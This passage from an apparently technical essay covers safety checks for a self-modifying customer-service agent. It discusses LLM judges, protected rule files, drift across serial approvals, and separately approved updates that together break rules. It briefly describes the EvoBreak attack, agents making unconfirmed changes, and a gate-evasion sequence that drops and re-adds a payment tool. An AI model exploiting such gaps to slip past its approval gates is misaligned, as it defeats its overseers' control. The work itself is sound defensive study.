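4. Each reply authorises one change at most.

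All four are safety properties, so the shop can prove them for a candidate's code or enforce them at a gateway, whatever the prompt contains. They prevent the agent from describing a $15 payment and then paying $150. They don't settle whether the reply expresses consent or whether the customer could understand the record. Qu and colleagues divide an agent's safeguards similarly. Two components attach actions such as "block" or "warn" to stated conditions, and two others contain only written guidance for the model.

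The proof covers less than the rule's name suggests. "Confirmation: verified" on a report would mean only that a reply existed, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the customer agreed. The shop has to write a separate constraint requiring the customer's agreement and find other evidence that it is met.

### A stricter rule

Alternatively, the shop can replace the intended rule with a stricter one that a computer can check. It could accept only a click on a button labelled "Refund $15 to my card". If every trace that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the intended rule, then

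Traces(candidate) ⊆ strict rule ⊆ intended rule.

A verifier can establish the first inclusion, but people have to judge the second because the intended rule has no exact definition. The second inclusion could fail if a child pressed the button, for instance. The keyword rule is a poor choice because it isn't stricter than the intended rule. It allows "yes, but not that one", and it blocks "go ahead", which the shop would probably accept.

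Strictness prevents some legitimate work. In Sikaroudi's experiment with Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 task-runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent made the change and broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent not to transfer customers because of pushback, but to restate the change and ask again. With GPT-4.1, it transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, 7 against 11. Because the model and the instructions changed together, it is unclear how much the new instructions helped.

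### Judges with known error rates

For the remainder, the shop can ask a language model whether each customer really agreed. On some questions, such a judge can be about as reliable as a person. Mao and colleagues had three people label 450 runs for harm and usefulness. Their independent judge matched the human majority on 93.56% of the runs, while pairs of people agreed with each other on 93.78%. Judges can also be much less reliable. Chen used three judges to decide whether summaries had kept a rule. The judges agreed with each other on 62% to 83% of cases, and one labelled every summary as having lost the rule.

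When violations are rare, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a change without real consent, and the judge does as well as the access-policy check, with 90.8% detection and 2.3% false alarms. It flags about 91 of the violations and about 2,300 harmless conversations, so 96% of its alarms are false. Blocking every flagged change would obstruct thousands of customers and still let through about nine bad changes.

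The shop can use the judge to estimate the violation rate instead. If q is the share of conversations flagged, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

violation rate = (q − f) / (d − f).

With the numbers above, q is about 2.39%, and the formula gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the shop believed f was 2.2% when it was 2.3%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Measuring f that precisely takes tens of thousands of human-labeled conversations, in addition to the trials needed to bound the rate of a rare violation. The judge is also a model with a prompt, so the shop has to keep both out of the agent's reach and measure the error rates again whenever either changes.

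### Leaving the wording to people

Finally, the shop can let the agent edit its other instructions but reserve the wording of its rules for people. This is easy to check because the rules are in a file that the agent can't write to, the harness copies them into every prompt, and a program confirms that the copy matches the original character for character. The same arrangement prevents the rules from being lost in summaries. In Chen's tests, putting the rules back after each compaction reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wang and colleagues used a program to collect users' constraints during a conversation and keep them apart from the summary, which raised the share that survived from 17% to over 90%.

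The text around a rule can lead an agent to break it even when the rule itself is intact. When Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. They left the rest of the summary unchanged, and in the example they describe, it presented deleting emails as the task. The shop therefore also has to test edits to the surrounding text, even if every rule stays word for word the same.

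This approach also takes up people's time and slows the agent down. An agent that finds an ambiguity in a rule can report it but has to wait for an answer, and the rule may stay out of date in the meantime. Even after a person approves new wording, it has to go through trials before the agent uses it. A manager can decide whether "mm-hm" should count as confirmation on the phone, because that depends on what the shop wants, but can't predict from the new sentence how the model will respond to it.

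## Whether a series of separately approved changes stays safe

Each check described so far compares a single candidate with a predecessor or a fixed standard. An agent that modifies itself every night goes through hundreds of these checks a year, and the shop needs to know what it can conclude from them about the resulting agent.

If every check is an exact proof of trace inclusion, the series is as good as a direct comparison with the first agent. Let A₀ be the original and A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ its successive versions. Then

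Traces(Aₙ) ⊆ Traces(Aₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Traces(A₀) ⊆ φ.

Exact refinement is transitive, so if each version refines the one before it, the hundredth version refines the first and keeps all of its trace properties. A series is also safe if someone proves every version against the same contract, as *SEVerA* does, or re-checks the same invariants at every release, as Soni did.

A series of separately approved changes can end up unsafe if the checks hide different actions at different steps. Suppose A₁ drops the tool `pay`. It passes because an agent that can't pay has fewer traces. A₂ then adds a tool called `pay` that works without approval. Compared with A₁, `pay` is a new action, so a check that hides new actions ignores it and A₂ passes too. The agent can now pay without approval, although the original couldn't. The shop can prevent this by fixing the set of compared actions at the start and never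 removing any from it.

### Small permitted losses

A statistical gate has to tolerate some small rise, m, in the violation rate. If v(A) is an agent's violation rate and each version may exceed its predecessor's rate by at most m, then after n changes

v(Aₙ) ≤ v(A₀) + nm.

If the margin allows each change to raise the violation rate by up to half a percentage point, forty changes could raise it by twenty points. An error budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the chance that the gate accepts a candidate outside the margin, and all forty candidates are within it.

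Twenty points is the worst case, and random rises and falls would partly cancel out. But if breaking a rule helps the agent score higher, a search for higher scores will tend to raise the rate of violations. Even changes that are mostly noise can do damage. In ZayxShawn's experiments, the usual acceptance rule let through many useless edits, and the smallest of the three models lost an average of 4.9 points of accuracy on separate problems. The largest had no net loss.

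### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for years. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, treatments can get steadily worse even though each one passes. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether bio-creep would also affect diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed allowing such updates under a procedure agreed in advance.

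In their simulations, a program classifies patients as sick or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises. The manufacturer proposes a version at every time step, and one of six policies decides whether to approve it, using newly collected patient data:

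- Fixed keeps the original version forever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline tests each version against the original, with a 5% error level.
- Reset tests each version against the latest approved one, with the same error level.
- BAC tests each version against every version approved so far. It keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 time steps below 0.2.
- BABR makes the same comparisons, but it gains extra allowance for errors whenever a version proves better than the last benchmark.

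The team ran each scenario 50 times. In the first, the manufacturer tries to cause bio-creep. Each proposal lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the next proposal does the reverse, so two approvals in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second, proposals improve for 15 steps and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. In the third, every proposal is 4 points better on both measures than the version in use.

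| Policy | Final sensitivity, deteriorating proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals | Average sensitivity, fast-improving proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Reset tested each update against the version before it, and lost more than 7 points in the first scenario by approving about nine updates that passed. Baseline, which tested each update against the original version, avoided that loss but did badly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved, Baseline kept approving versions that were worse than the current one because they were still better than the original.

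BAC and BABR did well in both scenarios, but they were slower to approve real improvements, so patients got a less accurate program in the meantime (third column). By the end, every policy except Fixed had reached about 80%. The delay lowered average sensitivity more in another scenario, where the manufacturer retrained the program on a growing set of data. The average there was 82.5% with BAC, 84.0% with Reset and 92.2% with Blind, although all three ended at about 95%. Blind approval works well when almost every proposal is good, but a regulator can't know that beforehand.

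The guarantee also covers only a limited period. If BAC had to control bad approvals indefinitely, each test would permanently use up some of the allowance, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### Which earlier version to compare with

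A comparison with the original limits the total loss, and a comparison with the latest version protects improvements made since. The airline-booking agent shows why a gate needs both. It made unconfirmed changes in about 23% of runs. Suppose a modification reduces this to 1%. A gate that compares candidates only with the original would let the next one go back to 23%, while a gate that uses only the latest version would let the rate creep up again by one margin at a time. Comparing with every approved version, as BAC does, gives a stronger limit if all the tests are right:

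v(Aₙ) ≤ min(v(A₀), …, v(Aₙ₋₁)) + m.

The violation rate is then never more than one margin above the best rate so far, however many changes the gate approves. The shop has to keep old versions working to run these comparisons, which may be difficult if those versions depend on a model that its provider has withdrawn.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) include testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers assess the cumulative effect of all planned modifications. China's medical regulator compares software retrained on new data with the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Small changes therefore can't add up to a significant one without a new review.

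Some current agents compare each new version only with the one before it. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about sports data that regularly merges or removes parts of its own harness. The system keeps the smaller harness if it does not perform meaningfully worse than the previous one. Small losses could add up over many rounds if nothing else improved.

A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated too, and replacing it can bring the drift back. Lonkar therefore requires a separate test of each new reference against the old one. If the K-th replacement is in use, the j-th replacement was allowed to lose at most ρⱼ, and candidates may now fall at most ε below the current reference, then

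total loss since the original ≤ ρ₁ + … + ρ_K + ε.

With five replacements of the reference, each allowing a loss of up to 0.2 points, and ε at 0.5 points, the agent can be at most 1.5 points worse than the original. Losses still add up, but only when someone replaces the reference, and the shop can limit the total. The sum is valid only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same distribution of inputs.

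### When the data shift

BAC and BABR also assume that the distribution of patients stays roughly constant, or at least that a version which is better now will still be better later. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where this assumption fails. Each proposal was worse on average than the version in use but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these proposals, and sensitivity averaged 68.7%. It would have averaged 71.2% if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

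Leaving a model unchanged isn't safe either. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text. When the model was left unchanged for a decade, its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

Feng's alternative runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those with better recent results. One strategy always abstains, which for the refund agent would mean passing the conversation to a human. This keeps the average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided the data shift by no more than a known amount at each step. In four simulations, a version with 12 strategies did at least as well as each individual strategy it was compared with. In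 one of them, designed to make an ordinary significance test fail, the data shifted every time that test approved an update.

This method needs correct labels for the monitoring data, and its guarantee covers only the average loss, which can stay low while rare violations increase.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

The limit of twenty points for forty changes applies only if the gate tests each candidate with all the earlier changes in place. If an agent tests several changes separately and then merges them, there is no such limit, because two changes that cause no violations on their own could together cause one in every conversation.

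*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how separately approved changes can be unsafe together. In its example, an agent lets members of an authorised group use any bank account on a list. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and another to its memory adds an account called BoA to the list. Neither update alone lets Bob use BoA. Together they let him use it, which nobody approved.

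To find such failures, the team used existing methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, none of which were attacks. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent in four configurations: with neither update, only the first, only the second, and both. A pair was eligible if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and neither update alone stopped it from doing its task. The pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place. The team checked the agent's actions, including its tool calls, as well as the safety label.

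They tested triples in the same way, which takes eight configurations, and counted a failure only if all seven smaller configurations were acceptable.

| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.01%) | 15 of 138 (10.87%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.18%) | too few eligible triples |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.53%) | 3 of 578 (0.52%) |

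There were 43 failures among pairs and 18 among triples. An approval gate that tested each update alone would have missed all of them, and one that also tested every pair would still have missed the 18 among triples.

The rates show that ordinary updates can interact this way without an attacker, but they are not estimates of how often this happens in deployed agents. The AgentDojo figures, for instance, come from 60 versions of one request to calculate a refund and a pool of only 11 updates, so many of the 22 failures may share a cause.

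Items of the same kind can interact too. Zhao and colleagues found that a web-browsing agent behaved unsafely more often when it retrieved more memories at once, even though each memory was harmless. Chen and colleagues describe an attack, EvoBreak, that exploits this kind of interaction by leading an agent to collect experiences that are harmless individually but weaken its safeguards when it uses them together.

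Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent has n memories, n prompts or skills, and n tools. The number of ways to combine one item from each of at least two kinds is

3n² + n³.

With 10 items of each kind, there are 1,300 combinations, and with 100 there are 1,030,000. Adding one tool when there are 100 items of each kind creates 10,200 new combinations. These counts exclude combinations of several memories.

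### A monitor for interactions

Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations only when the agent is about to use them. Their monitor records groups of items that might affect the same action. When the agent gains a new item, the monitor proposes groups that combine it with related items, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. The monitor then tracks which items the agent is using. Once the same decision involves every item in a group, a checker judges the action before it takes effect. In the example, the group would contain Bob's membership and the BoA entry, so the monitor would call the checker only when a request involved both.

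Across the three benchmarks, the monitor reduced failures among pairs from 43 to 3. Checking every action left 1 failure but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task, compared with 20 to 33 seconds for the monitor. SHE, which retests the whole harness after each update, left 12 failures. Such tests reveal only the interactions that the test tasks trigger.

The monitor can miss a dangerous combination that no person or model has put in the record. The experiment judged actions by each benchmark's own definition of a violation. It therefore supports the claim that the monitor triggers checks at the right moments, but an organization using the monitor would still need its own checker, which could be wrong.

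### Stating what each part assumes

Computer scientists have a method for approving parts separately without missing interactions, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Let M₁ and M₂ be parts that run together, and let E describe how M₁ assumes the other part will behave. If each letter stands for a set of permitted behaviours, the rule is:

If the first part is safe with any partner that behaves as E allows (M₁ ∥ E ⊆ φ), and the second part behaves as E allows (M₂ ⊆ E), then the two parts are safe together (M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊆ φ).

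Replacing E with M₂ can only remove behaviours from the combined system, so M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∥ E ⊆ φ.

Suppose the constraint is that Bob must never use BoA. The prompt that adds Bob to the group is safe only if the memory doesn't list BoA. The old memory met this condition, but the updated one doesn't. If the shop had recorded the condition when it approved the prompt, it would have rejected the memory update. Testing the updates separately missed the problem because each test was valid only if the other part stayed the same, and both parts changed.

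Sharygina, Chaki and colleagues (2005), in *Dynamic Component Substitutability Analysis*, automated this kind of check for C programs. A new component may do things the old one couldn't, as long as the whole system still satisfies φ. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption E, a model checker tests both conditions of the rule, and each counterexample is either a real violation or a reason to correct E. After an upgrade, the algorithm rechecks its old results against the new component and continues from there. The method can handle several upgrades at once, which Sharygina and colleagues consider essential because changes in different components often interact.

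The test system was an industrial communication protocol with seven components and more than a million combined states. Verifying the original system took 0.8 to 3.6 seconds, depending on the property and component, and checking an upgrade took 10 to 24 milliseconds. These were favourable cases because the old assumptions were still sufficient after every upgrade.

Newer tools use language models to help write the assumptions. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system that checks code using a contract for each function, which states what the function assumes and guarantees. Language-model agents do the work that requires judgement, and a solver verifies the results within set limits on how far the program runs. If the solver finds a counterexample that couldn't occur in practice, the agents refine the contracts.

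### When the parts are text

The shop could use this method on its refund agent only if it knew what each part guarantees. Nobody can prove M₂ ⊆ E if M₂ is a prompt or a saved memory, because its effect depends on the model.

One solution is to attach the guarantee to the code around the model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an approach that treats the model as a source of unpredictable answers inside a finite-state machine, with separate specifications for memory, tools and skills. The guarded model calls in *SEVerA* work similarly. Editing a prompt therefore doesn't invalidate the proofs about other parts.

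The shop can also store the authorised group and the list of accounts in database tables instead of in the text. A program can then check after every update that no member of the group has access to a forbidden account, without predicting how the model will interpret a sentence about Bob.

For the remaining text, a language model could write down what each memory or instruction assumes and look for conflicts. *FM-Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to large programs, using a model to reason about whether each component meets a specification written in ordinary language. Checking for conflicts this way may find many of them, but it can't replace a proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked to review it.

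Otherwise the shop can rely only on its trials. It should record the version of every part with each result and repeat the trials when any part changes. An agent that saves a memory after every conversation changes a part each time. To avoid constantly repeating the trials, the shop could freeze the memory between them or enforce its most important constraints at the gateway, where they hold for every combination of prompts and memories. The gateway then needs its own protected lists. If it read the authorised group from the agent's prompt and the accounts from its memory, it would let Bob use BoA too.
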